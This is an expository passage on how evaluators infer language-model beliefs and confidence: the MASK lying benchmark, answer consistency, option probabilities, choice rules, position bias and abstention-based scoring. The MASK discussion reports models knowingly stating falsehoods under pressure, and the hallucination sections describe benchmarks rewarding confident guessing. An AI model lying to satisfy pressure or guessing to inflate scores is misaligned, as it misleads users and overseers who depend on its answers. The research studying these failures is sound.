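Some evaluations treat an answer as a belief that the model either has or lacks. A prominent example is *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which uses 1,500 test cases to measure whether models lie under pressure. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends someone to accept as true. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives to a factual question when it is not under pressure to deceive, as long as its answers to related questions are consistent with that answer.

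One example on the leaderboard page for Scale Labs' *MASK* is the question of whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. The evaluators ask it three separate times in neutral terms. If the answers agree, they ask two related questions once each, and if those answers are also consistent, they attribute a belief to the model. For propositions about a number, they only repeat the direct question. They also give the model a task in which a falsehood would be useful, such as drafting a press statement. A second language model classifies the position each response takes. If the response to that task contradicts the belief, the case counts as a lie. If the neutral answers were inconsistent, the model has "no belief" on the matter and cannot have lied. In about a quarter of the cases on the leaderboard, the prompt supplies the relevant facts, so the evaluators skip the belief questions.

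Agreement across the neutral prompts is good evidence that the model's answer is steady in that setting, but poor evidence that its credence is high. A model that always picks the option it considers more likely will answer "no" all three times whether its credence in "no" is 0.51 or 0.99. The related questions test whether the model's answers fit together, but a model with a weak credence can pass that test too. If its credence in a claim is 0.51, its credence in whatever the claim implies must be at least 0.51, so it will affirm both.

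Disagreement between answers does not show that a model lacks a belief either. A model with a credence of 0.6 in each of two independent claims should affirm each when asked about them separately, but deny that both are true, since its credence in the conjunction is only 0.36. Those three answers are logically inconsistent, but the credences behind them are coherent. Occasional slips can also cause disagreement. A model that slips independently on 3% of answers would slip at least once in five answers about 14% of the time. Strong models still make such slips. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on families of four closely related easy problems. The best five models got 96% to 98% of single answers right but solved all four problems in only 85.8% of families on average. Independent errors at 97% accuracy would give about 89%.

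The benchmark's honesty score is one minus the share of cases in which the model lies, so a case in which the model has no consistent belief counts the same as an honest one. Scale Labs acknowledges that this benefits models with unclear beliefs. Ren and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied in 13.1% of cases, was honest in 13.9%, and in the rest evaded the question or had no consistent belief. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% and was honest in 47.6%, so its honesty score is lower, at 73 compared with Llama's 87. Among the cases in which each model either lied or was honest, Llama lied 49% of the time and Claude 36%.

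The same issue affects the paper's finding that models trained with more computing power are less honest, with a rank correlation of −0.60. The correlation weakens when Ren and colleagues exclude cases where the model has no belief. It disappears when they also count a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts.

The lying rate also mixes confidence with willingness to deceive. Suppose a true answer is worth one point to a model, and the pressure adds a bonus b for answering "no". A model with a credence of p in "yes" switches to "no" when b exceeds 2p − 1. The bonus must therefore exceed 0.10 at a credence of 0.55, and 0.98 at a credence of 0.99. MASK counts both answers as lies, although the first model's credence in its answer is 0.45 and the second's is 0.01.

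The benchmark's verdicts aren't arbitrary, despite these objections. When Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, in a prompt meant to remove the pressure, its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases labelled as honest or as lies. Checking only one proposition per case may make the benchmark too lenient, because models often lie about something else in the same response, according to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025). That paper considers this bias less serious for comparing models than for identifying individual lies.

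Agreement across repeated samples is also weak evidence that a model will give the same answer in a different context. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly in all of 30 samples. When they added misleading context, such as messages in which other agents agreed on a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. This drop does not prove that the model lacked beliefs, because other people's testimony is evidence and deferring to it can be reasonable.

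Asking about related facts better predicted which answers would last. Xu and colleagues ranked questions by how reliably the model also answered roughly eight related questions correctly. Under pressure from simulated peers, the Qwen3 model's accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the top 35% of questions and by 28.8 points on the bottom 35%. This gives some support to MASK's use of related questions, although a model may do well on them because it knows more about the subject.

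*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) measures how far a model's whole distribution of outputs, not only its chosen answer, shifts when an evaluator adds neutral context on the same topic. This can show that the model's preference for an answer is weakening before the answer changes.

### The evidence behind a credence

Even an evaluator who knew the credence exactly would not know how much evidence it rested on. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias. An observer who starts out thinking every bias equally likely, and then sees k heads in n tosses, should give the next toss a probability of heads of

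(k + 1) / (n + 2).

An observer who has seen one head in two tosses and another who has seen twenty heads in forty both give heads a probability of 0.5. If the next toss is heads, the first observer moves to 3/5, or 0.60, and the second only to 22/43, or 0.51. Li and colleagues use "content" for a belief's current prediction and "weight" for the number of new observations the belief is worth.

They measure the weight a model gives to earlier tosses by appending sixteen new ones, of which a quarter or three quarters are heads, and asking for an estimate. If the estimate follows the earlier proportion of heads with slope a and the new proportion with slope S, the weight is 16a/S. For an ideal observer, the weight equals the number of earlier tosses.

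The experiments reverse the coin example by keeping the evidence equal and looking for differences in how models revise their estimates. Each model sees 64 earlier tosses either as a written-out sequence or as a count of heads and tails. An ideal observer would treat the two alike, but the nine open-weight models did not. They gave the 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 observations when shown a sequence and 9 to 151 when shown a count, depending on the model and on which of two ways it was asked for the estimate. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest, with 8 billion.

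In six of the models, Li and colleagues also picked out cases in which the two formats had produced estimates within 0.02 of each other. In five of the six, the same sixteen new tosses then moved the two estimates by clearly different amounts. The count-based estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the sequence-based one in four of these models, and the sequence-based estimate moved 2.5 times as far in the fifth.

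Li and colleagues propose that the models re-estimate from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a running tally of the evidence. When three of the models reasoned in writing first, they wrote down the counts and then weighted the 64 tosses as 58 to 67 observations in either format. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both formats a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave a count 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight it gave a sequence. These results concern coin tosses described in a prompt, and beliefs acquired in training may behave differently.

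A credence about a single toss does not reflect how much evidence the observer has, but credences about several tosses together do. The observer that has seen two tosses should give two heads in a row a probability of 0.30, and the observer that has seen forty should give it 0.26. A forced choice among the four possible pairs of results would still not distinguish them, because two heads and two tails are tied as the most likely pairs for both observers.

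## Answer letters and repeated samples

An evaluator who can read the probability a model gives each option can see which option came second and how far it was behind the first. Whether these probabilities are the model's credences depends on where the evaluator reads them and on how the model turns credences into answers.

### From scores to a letter

The procedure that Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, used with three small open-weight models is typical. The prompt gives a question and four options labelled A to D, and ends with the word "Answer:". An instruction tells the model to output only the letter. The network then gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit. The program keeps the logits z of the four letters, discards the rest and applies a softmax:

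P(A) = exp(z(A)) / [exp(z(A)) + exp(z(B)) + exp(z(C)) + exp(z(D))],

and likewise for B, C and D. Logits of 15, 14, 14 and 12 give probabilities of about 0.56, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.03. The program records the largest, A, as the answer.

Only the differences between the logits matter, so logits of 5, 4, 4 and 2 would give the same four probabilities. The result would also look the same whether the four letters held 99% of the probability over the whole vocabulary or a billionth of it. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) therefore distinguishes a letter's raw probability from its share of the letters' total. If "A" has a raw probability of 0.30 and the other letters have 0.10 between them, the share of "A" is 0.75, although the model will probably begin its reply with something else, such as a space or the first word of an explanation.

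Many companies don't release these probabilities. According to *MORABLES* (2025), OpenAI's interface gave them for GPT-4o's twenty most likely tokens, but nothing similar was available for Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and two reasoning models. Without the probabilities, the evaluator has to estimate them from repeated answers. With a hundred samples, the estimate of a probability of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.05.

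The estimate also depends on the sampling temperature, a number T by which the software divides the logits before sampling. At T = 1, option probabilities of (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) produce answers in those proportions. At T = 0.5 the proportions become about (0.66, 0.24, 0.11), and as T approaches zero every answer is A. An evaluator who knows T can estimate the original probabilities by raising each frequency to the power T and rescaling, as long as T is not so low that the other options never appear.

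### Scoring the full answer text

An evaluator can also score the wording of each option instead of its letter. The program takes the probability of the option's first token, appends that token to the prompt, takes the probability of the second, and so on. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that the model would write exactly that text. *JET* (2026) scores answers this way, adding log probabilities instead of multiplying and normalizing each token's probability over the whole vocabulary.

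Qian and colleagues compare three layouts. In the cloze layout, the prompt contains the question without the options, and the program scores each answer text as a continuation. In the multiple-choice layout, the prompt includes labelled options, and the program scores the letters. In the hybrid layout, the prompt includes the options without labels, and the program scores the texts. The cloze layout doesn't require the model to connect a letter with an option, but the model can't compare the options, and an option such as "all of the above" makes no sense without the others.

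Long answers have a disadvantage when a program scores each answer by the probability of its text. An answer of two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each scores 0.25, while an answer of four tokens with a probability of 0.6 each scores 0.13. One remedy is to divide the logarithm of the score by the number of characters. Another is to subtract the logarithm of the answer's probability without the question, so that phrases gain no advantage from being common. These corrections may improve the ranking of the options, but the results are no longer probabilities that the model assigned to anything, and with the second correction the score can exceed 1.

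The layout can affect which model looks best. Qian and colleagues scored six Norwegian models with a cloze setup and a letter setup, and one ranking was largely the reverse of the other (a rank correlation of −0.6). The setups also normalised and averaged the scores differently, so the layout may not be the only cause. Anyone reading a credence from option probabilities still has to choose among several distributions over the same options.

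### What noisy choices reveal

Repeating a question adds nothing if the answerer always picks its best response, but if it follows a noisy choice rule, the frequencies of its responses contain information that a single answer lacks.

Lin, Yin and Liu (2026), in *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models*, set out a general theory of such choices, developed largely to predict how people travel. The answerer chooses a probability q(r) for each response r so as to maximise

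q(1)U(1) + q(2)U(2) + … − Λ(q),

where U(r) is the expected payoff of r and Λ is a convex cost. The cost may represent the effort of working out which response is best, or simply describe noise. In the usual examples it is lowest when the choices are evenly spread and rises as they concentrate on one response.

The highest value the answerer can reach, Ω, is a smoothed version of the best-score function, G. Its slope with respect to U(r) is q(r). If U(r) rises by a tiny amount ε and the answerer keeps its choice probabilities, its total rises by q(r)ε. Adjusting the probabilities adds only a term of order ε², because they were already optimal. Economists call this the Williams–Daly–Zachary theorem. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) shows that Ω and the cost are convex conjugates, the same relation that links G to the prices of responses. Unlike the slope of G, the slope of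 Ω can change gradually within a cell, so two credences in the same cell can produce different frequencies.

The form of the cost determines the choice rule. If Λ is μ times the sum of q(r) ln q(r), which is the negative of Shannon's entropy multiplied by μ, the result is a softmax over expected payoffs:

q(r) = exp(U(r)/μ) / [exp(U(1)/μ) + exp(U(2)/μ) + …].

Here μ is also called a temperature, but it is a property of the answerer, not of the sampling software. Suppose an answerer has credences of (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) in A, B and C, and gets one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. At μ = 0.1 it picks A, B and C with frequencies of about (0.84, 0.11, 0.04). An evaluator who knows the rule can recover the credences from these frequencies. The credence in A exceeds the credence in B by 0.1 × ln(0.84/0.11), or about 0.2, and exceeds the credence in C by about 0.3. Since the three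 credences sum to one, they must be 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The answerer with credences of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) would give an answer other than A only about once in 8,000 samples, so a modest number of samples is enough to tell the two answerers apart.

To infer credences from answer frequencies, the evaluator has to know the rule the answerer uses to choose. An answerer with the same credences that samples in proportion to them would produce frequencies of (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). Conversely, frequencies of (0.84, 0.11, 0.04) are compatible with very different beliefs, depending on the rule.

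| Choice rule | Credence in A | Credence in B | Credence in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling in proportion to credences | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Softmax over expected payoffs, μ = 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Softmax over expected payoffs, μ = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Softmax over expected payoffs, μ = 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

If the evaluator knows only that the rule is some softmax, the credence in A could be anything from just above one third to 0.75. The options rank in the same order in every row, so the evaluator can infer the ranking from the frequencies but not the size of the gaps.

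The rule need not be a softmax. Karlström and Persson (2026), in *Information Geometry of Bounded Rationality*, note that the softmax depends on using Shannon's entropy to measure the penalty, and that other penalties lead to other rules. Lin and colleagues give the example of a penalty equal to μ/2 times the sum of the squared choice probabilities, which can make some frequencies exactly zero. With credences of (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and μ = 1, this penalty makes it optimal to sample in proportion to the credences. At μ = 0.25 the frequencies are (0.90, 0.10, 0). At μ = 0.2 or below the answerer always picks A, so repeated samples reveal no more than one answer does.

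Changing the payoffs can help identify the rule. Suppose the evaluator repeats the test with the earlier two-point penalty for answering A when C is true. The expected payoffs for A, B and C are then 0.10, 0.30 and 0.20, and the softmax answerer with μ = 0.1 shifts to frequencies of about (0.09, 0.67, 0.24). An answerer that samples in proportion to its credences stays at (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), because the penalty doesn't change its credences.

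For a softmax answerer, the two tests together determine μ. The logarithm of the ratio of A answers to B answers is 2 on the first test and −2 on the second. This drop of 4 must equal the two-point penalty times the credence in C, divided by μ, so the credence in C is 2μ. From the first test, the credence in B is then 3μ and the credence in A is 5μ. The three credences sum to one, so μ is 0.1. This works only if the model acts on the points the prompt announces, and if neither μ nor the credences change between the tests.

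Sampling single letters at temperature 1 only reproduces the option probabilities, so it can't show how those probabilities relate to any credences the network may have.

### When the probability lies outside the options

An evaluator can also read the probabilities at a point where the model is about to do something other than answer the evaluator's question. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a forecasting task. One model writes a short note about a passage, and a reader that sees only the note answers a multiple-choice question on the passage. A forecaster sees the note and the question and predicts how many of a hundred such readers would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The forecaster's prompt quotes the whole question, including its instruction to answer with A, B, C or D.

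In one case, Qwen3-4B gave the letter "A" nearly all the probability at the first position of its answer, and the five permitted numbers together got about five parts in a trillion. When it could write freely, it answered the quoted question with "A" and then gave its forecast, 50, on the next line. A program that rescales the five numbers' first-position probabilities to sum to one still returns a complete and normal-looking forecast.

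Guo and colleagues tested nine models on 64 questions. For every model, the median total probability of the permitted numbers was below one half, and for Qwen3-4B it was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. When the researchers deleted the quoted instruction, the three Qwen3 models they tested no longer began their replies with an answer letter. The prompts for two other models lacked a final space, so the most likely next token was often a space or a line break. In another model, Phi-3, all five numbers began with the same token, so the first token could not distinguish them.

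The remedy was to start the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about". This raised the median total above one half for all nine models. On 240 passages, Guo and colleagues then checked whether the forecasts were higher when the reader turned out to be right. They measured this by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The average AUC for three Qwen3 models rose from 0.493, no better than guessing, to 0.615. The improved forecasts were still poor as probabilities, with a Brier score of 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

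Even when the answer options have a low total probability, their relative probabilities can still be useful. The widely used software library lm-polygraph measures confidence by asking a model whether its own answer is true and reading the probability of the token "True". On 500 trivia questions, this method had an average AUC of 0.473 for three Qwen3 models, which mostly gave the highest probability to the labels "(A" and "(B" instead. Comparing "True" only with "False" at the same position raised the AUC to 0.860, even though the two words together typically had less than a ten-millionth of the probability. In the forecasting task, the same kind of comparison did no better than chance. A low total is therefore a warning that the scores may be useless, and an evaluator has to check them against actual outcomes.

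The softmax makes the probabilities sum to one whether or not any option is true, so the letters can hold nearly all the probability even when every option is false. Song and Park replaced the right answer to each question with the words "No Answer", which then became the correct choice. On a sample from MMLU, a large set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the three models' average accuracy fell from 60.2% to 17.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The models usually switched to one of the false options. A high probability may therefore mean only that an option looks better than the others.

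Models also favor some options over others even without the question. When Song and Park masked every word of the question, the models still picked the right ending for 58% of the four-option items in HellaSwag, a test of everyday situations. The resulting probabilities aren't credences about the question, because the models had no access to it.

### Letters and their order

Moving an option from A to C often changes a model's answer, so option probabilities don't measure only a credence. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) tested four models on 1,140 MMLU questions with the options in every rotated order. The chosen option changed at least once on 20% of questions for GPT-4.1 mini, 23% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 31% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 55% for Llama 3.1 8B.

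A simple model of letter preference shows how this can happen. Suppose a language model's credences in three options X, Y and Z are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the option probabilities are proportional to these credences, and the language model then doubles the weight of whichever option is labeled A. If X is labeled A, the weights are 1.00, 0.30 and 0.20, so X is chosen. If Y is labeled A, they are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.20, so Y is chosen. With credences of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, X is chosen in every order. Reordering thus gives a rough measure of the margin. Under these assumptions, if the answer never changes, the leading option must have at least twice the credence of the next.

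Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested 41 models on 12 benchmarks and found that when the options were reordered, answers tended to change on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities in the original order. The gap between those probabilities distinguished questions whose answers changed from those whose answers stayed the same, with a median AUC of 0.85.

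They also proved that a common measure of letter bias mixes how often a model changes its answer when the options are rotated with how strongly it favors certain letters when it does. The measure is the standard deviation of each letter's share of the answers, taken over every rotation of every question. A question whose answer stays with the same option contributes one answer to each letter, so it adds no unevenness. The measure therefore equals the share of questions whose answer changes, multiplied by the standard deviation among those questions alone. A model that often changes its answer and mildly prefers A can have the same score as one that rarely changes its answer but has a strong preference.

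Different corrections work on different factors. In the simple model, averaging the logarithms of each option's probability over all the rotations and rescaling would recover the credences exactly, because each option gets the bonus for A once. Real models don't fit the simple model exactly. When Ok and colleagues estimated each model's average letter preference and divided it out, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst position for the right answer shrank from 16.7 to 9.6 percentage points, but the answers changed almost as often as before. Multiplying each option's probability under one order by its probability under the reverse order cut the gap to 8.2 points and removed about a third of the changes. It also raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points.

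Position bias is smaller in larger models and with written reasoning, but it doesn't always disappear. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the right answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, and so on. When the models answered directly, the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Adding "Let's think step by step" cut the gap to 5.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4, but left it at 3.6 for GPT-5.2. In Chinese, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even with that instruction.

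Accuracy can differ little between positions even when many answers change, since the changes may cancel out. In Hanna and Feng's tests, reasoning reduced the spread in Llama's accuracy across positions from 5.6 to 0.8 points, but its answers still changed on 53% of questions. *GYROval* (2026) notes that researchers also disagree about which letters or positions models favour. For models that return only text, it recommends varying the order of the options.

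### Letter probabilities after written reasoning

Most capable models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which changes what the probability of an answer letter measures. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to A in 70 runs out of 100 and to B in the other 30, and each run ends with a sentence that names the answer. The model picks A only 70% of the time, but the probability of the final letter is close to 1 in every run because it measures little more than whether the model will copy down its own conclusion.

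*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a problem with its preregistered plan to compare token probabilities and stated confidence with the truth. Once a model's reasoning had named an answer, it strongly biased the probability of the final answer letter. Reading the first token of the reply avoids this bias but may miss the answer altogether, since a reasoning model's reply seldom begins with the answer letter.

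*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) takes an intermediate approach on two of its datasets. It stops the reasoning 95% of the way through, asks for a one-token answer and reads the probabilities for that token. This can measure which answer a model favors before it has fully committed to one, but the probabilities depend on the stopping point, and at 50% the model might favor a different answer.

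The share of complete runs that agree on a final answer reflects the variation between lines of reasoning. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compared this agreement rate with the probability of the top option in models that read images as well as text. The option probability was the best calibrated of three measures in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset when the models answered without reasoning, and agreement was best in 13 of 16 when they reasoned first. In one model, reasoning raised the calibration error of the option probability from 0.047 to 0.200. Agreement between runs is therefore the more sensible measure for reasoning models, although the rule that connects it to credences is just as uncertain.

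### Option probabilities as measurements of belief

One argument for treating option probabilities as credences comes from how developers train models. In the first stage of training, a model receives a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. This penalty is a strictly proper scoring rule, so a model minimizes its expected penalty by giving each possible continuation a probability equal to its true frequency. Where text usually continues with the right answer, those frequencies should follow the evidence about which answer is right. But where a misconception is more common in text than the truth, the model scores best by giving the misconception the higher probability.

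Option probabilities also contain information that the chosen answer leaves out. Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Inference*, put 12,032 ten-option questions to DeepSeek-V3.2. The top option had an average probability of 0.554 when the answer was right and 0.249 when it was wrong. The second most probable option is often something the model partly knows. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, looked at questions that four small models answered wrongly in their own words. Given a list of options, three of the models could pick the right answer to more than half of these questions. The right answer's rank among the candidates' first-token probabilities distinguished such near misses from real gaps in knowledge with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.82, compared with 0.49 to 0.66 for the models' confidence in their own wrong replies.

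These results give more reason to trust the order of the probabilities than their size. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Song and Park's version of Qwen 2.5 7B gave its top option an average probability of 0.988 but was right 86.5% of the time. Sun's figures show the opposite error: they imply an average top probability of about 0.43 across all the questions, but accuracy was 60.7%. A miscalibrated model could still have the credences that its option probabilities suggest, but training offers another explanation. After initial training, developers train models to follow instructions and earn rewards, which can concentrate the output on one choice without changing what the model knows. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found this effect in the opening words of free replies. After instruction tuning, one model put nearly all its probability on a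 single first token, but replies forced to begin with other tokens were correct about as often.

Evaluators often correct for this by dividing the logits by a temperature that makes the average confidence match the accuracy on a set of test questions. Users can rely on the adjusted probability to judge how far to trust an answer, but it matches the model's credence only if that credence was already calibrated. A model with overconfident beliefs would get the same correction as one with well-calibrated beliefs whose output probabilities are too extreme.

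The probabilities of the losing options are even harder to interpret. Song and Park measured how evenly each model divided the remaining probability among them. If options A, B and C have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, for example, the remainder splits 60 to 40 between B and C. If this split reflected how plausible the wrong answers were, different models should tend to divide the remainder evenly on the same questions. The average rank correlation in evenness between the three small models was between 0.03 and 0.18, depending on the benchmark. The models' beliefs about the wrong answers may differ, but when the top option has a probability of 0.99, quirks of wording and training can easily affect the remaining 0.01 more than any belief does.

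A model's answer may also change when it thinks again. Sun asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to reconsider the 61% of questions on which its first distribution looked uncertain, without telling it whether it had been right. Accuracy over the whole set rose from 60.7% to 84.0%. The first distribution was good at showing where another attempt would help, but it did not predict well what the model could work out. Evaluators should use the first distribution to predict quick answers, but they need the answer frequencies after reasoning to predict a model that reasons before acting.

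## Adding "I don't know" and a penalty for errors

An evaluator who sees only the chosen answer can still tell a confident model from a hesitant one, by letting the model decline to answer and taking points off for errors. Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. A model with a credence of p in its top option expects to gain

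p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

from answering. This is positive only if p is greater than t, so t is the threshold at which the model should switch from declining to answering. A penalty of one point puts the threshold at 0.5, a penalty of three at 0.75 and a penalty of nine at 0.9.

Under right-or-wrong marking, an answerer with credences of (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and one with credences of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) would both answer A. With a penalty of three points for an error, the first should decline because its expected score for answering A is −1, while the second's is 0.92.

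### The cell for abstaining

In the triangle of credences for three options, answering A ties with abstaining along the line a = t, which is parallel to the side opposite corner A. The cell for abstaining contains every point where no credence exceeds t. If t is below one third, the cell is empty, because some option always has a credence of at least one third. Between one third and one half, the cell is an upside-down triangle around the centre. At one half, its corners reach the midpoints of the sides. Above one half, it has six sides, and the cells for A, B and C shrink towards the corners and no longer touch one another.

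At t = 0.5 the four cells are triangles of equal area. If every point in the large triangle is equally likely, the response carries 2 bits, compared with 1.585 when the model has to pick an option. No other threshold does better, because one of four possible responses can't carry more than 2 bits.

At t = 0.75 the cell for each answer is a triangle with sides a quarter as long as the large one's, so it has one sixteenth of the area. Abstention covers the other thirteen sixteenths, or about 81%, and the response carries

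(13/16) log₂(16/13) + (3/16) log₂ 16 ≈ 0.99 bits.

| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Share of abstentions | Bits per response | Average credence in the option, if the model answers | Share of variance in the credences that the response accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstaining | 0 | 0% | 1.58 | 0.61 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 25% | 2.00 | 0.67 | 75% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 81% | 0.99 | 0.83 | 42% |
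| 0.9 | 9 | 97% | 0.24 | 0.93 | 10% |

A stricter threshold can thus reveal more about the credences behind confident answers but less overall. At t = 0.75, an evaluator who guesses that the model's credence in its chosen option is 0.83 has a root-mean-square error of 0.06, compared with 0.14 for the best guess after a forced choice. But the model usually abstains, and an abstention doesn't show which option it considered most likely. After an abstention, each credence has a standard deviation of 0.20, not much below the 0.24 before the model responded.

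These figures assume an even spread of credences. If a model's top credence is always above 0.9, it never answers "I don't know" at a threshold of 0.75, and the extra response is wasted. A threshold is informative when the model's top credences fall on both sides of it.

### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Most tests of language models in effect set t to zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this helps explain why models still hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods, after developers have tried to train them not to. The paper traces many of these errors to initial training. For example, someone's birthday may appear only once in the training text, and a model can't work it out from any pattern. The model could still say that it doesn't know, but the usual scoring discourages this.

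If a right answer scores one, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, any answer with even a small chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. This holds whatever the model believes. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" could score below a fair reply that contained hallucinations.

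*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version published in *Nature*, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of them correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, but with a one-point penalty for each error, the same answers would average −0.56 points for o4-mini and −0.05 for GPT-5-mini.

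Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the question, along with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for wrong answers. Some national exams already announce such a penalty. They want developers to add these instructions to the benchmarks they already compete on, because a separate test for hallucination would have little influence by comparison. The paper calls a model behaviourally calibrated if, at every target, it answers exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the target. An evaluator can check for this by comparing accuracy and error rates across targets, without asking the model for a probability.

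The 2026 paper mostly uses an equivalent rule that gives t points for abstaining and none for an error. Subtracting t from every payoff and dividing by 1 − t turns it into the penalty rule, so the cells are the same. Kalai and colleagues used the equivalent rule to test a simple way of reducing hallucinations, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. With no marking rule in the question, this method cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the rule for t = 0.5 in the question, the method raised the model's score, converted to the penalty scale, from 0.46 to 0.55.

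### Objections and replies

Kalai and colleagues argue that making models more accurate won't eliminate the problem. Some questions have no available answer, so a model marked on accuracy will always have something to guess at. The 2025 paper makes a similar point about web search, which still leaves a model with a reason to guess when it finds nothing useful. Hallucinations are not inevitable, though, since a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else.

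Another objection is that benchmarks can ask models to state probabilities instead, as *Humanity's Last Exam* does. Kalai and colleagues reply that a model could get every question wrong and still have zero calibration error if it stated 0% confidence each time. They would often prefer that such a model withhold its answers, because some users ignore warnings. That is a good reason to test abstention in a product, but a weaker reason to measure credence by abstention, because an honest probability reveals more than a refusal.

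The choice of threshold is also somewhat arbitrary, because the harm from an error depends on who is asking and why. Kalai and colleagues accept this in their 2025 paper, but argue that stating the threshold at least makes the marking fair and allows one model to be the best at every threshold. If the threshold is hidden, a model that abstains often and one that rarely abstains will each score best under some penalties. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a threshold, and that right, wrong and abstain are crude categories that leave out hedged answers and differences between small and large mistakes.

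The incentive argument shows what a score-maximising test-taker would do, but a trained model may not be one, so the argument also needs a link between marking and behaviour. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The proposed link is that developers choose data, algorithms and models by their benchmark scores. This is plausible, but the comparison of marking rules on SimpleQA doesn't test it, because no model was trained under either rule.

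Training rewards can shape abstention more directly. *TIAR* (2026) notes that a reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining fixes the confidence threshold for answering at 0.5. A model that learned this policy perfectly might keep using 0.5 even when a prompt set a different penalty.

### A payment rule that multiplies

The rules so far add up points over questions. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, studied a rule that multiplies instead. They wanted to pay online data labellers in a way that would get them to skip any question on which their confidence was below a threshold t. The employer mixes in check questions with known answers, which the workers can't recognise, and bases the payment on those.

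With three check questions, a threshold of one half and a maximum payment of 80 cents, the reward starts at 10 cents. Each right answer to a check question doubles it, a skipped question leaves it unchanged and any wrong answer reduces it to zero. In general, if the threshold is t, a right answer multiplies the reward by 1/t. Giving an answer that has probability p of being right therefore multiplies the expected reward by p/t, so answering is better than skipping only if p is greater than t.

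Shah and Zhou proved that no other truthful rule satisfies a condition they call "no free lunch": a worker whose attempted answers to the check questions are all wrong must get the minimum payment. Take that minimum to be zero. A worker whose confidence is exactly t must be indifferent between answering and skipping, so for any fixed results on the other check questions,

t × (payment if right) + (1 − t) × (payment if wrong) = payment if skipped.

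If a worker gets one check question wrong and skips the rest, the condition requires a payment of zero. When the equation is applied to one of the skipped questions, its right-hand side is therefore zero. Payments can't be negative, so both payments on the left must also be zero, and the worker gets nothing even if the second answer is right. Repeating the step for the other skipped questions shows that a single wrong answer always reduces the payment to zero. The "wrong" term in the equation therefore disappears, so a right answer must pay 1/t times as much as a skip. This gives the multiplicative rule, and the maximum payment fixes its scale.

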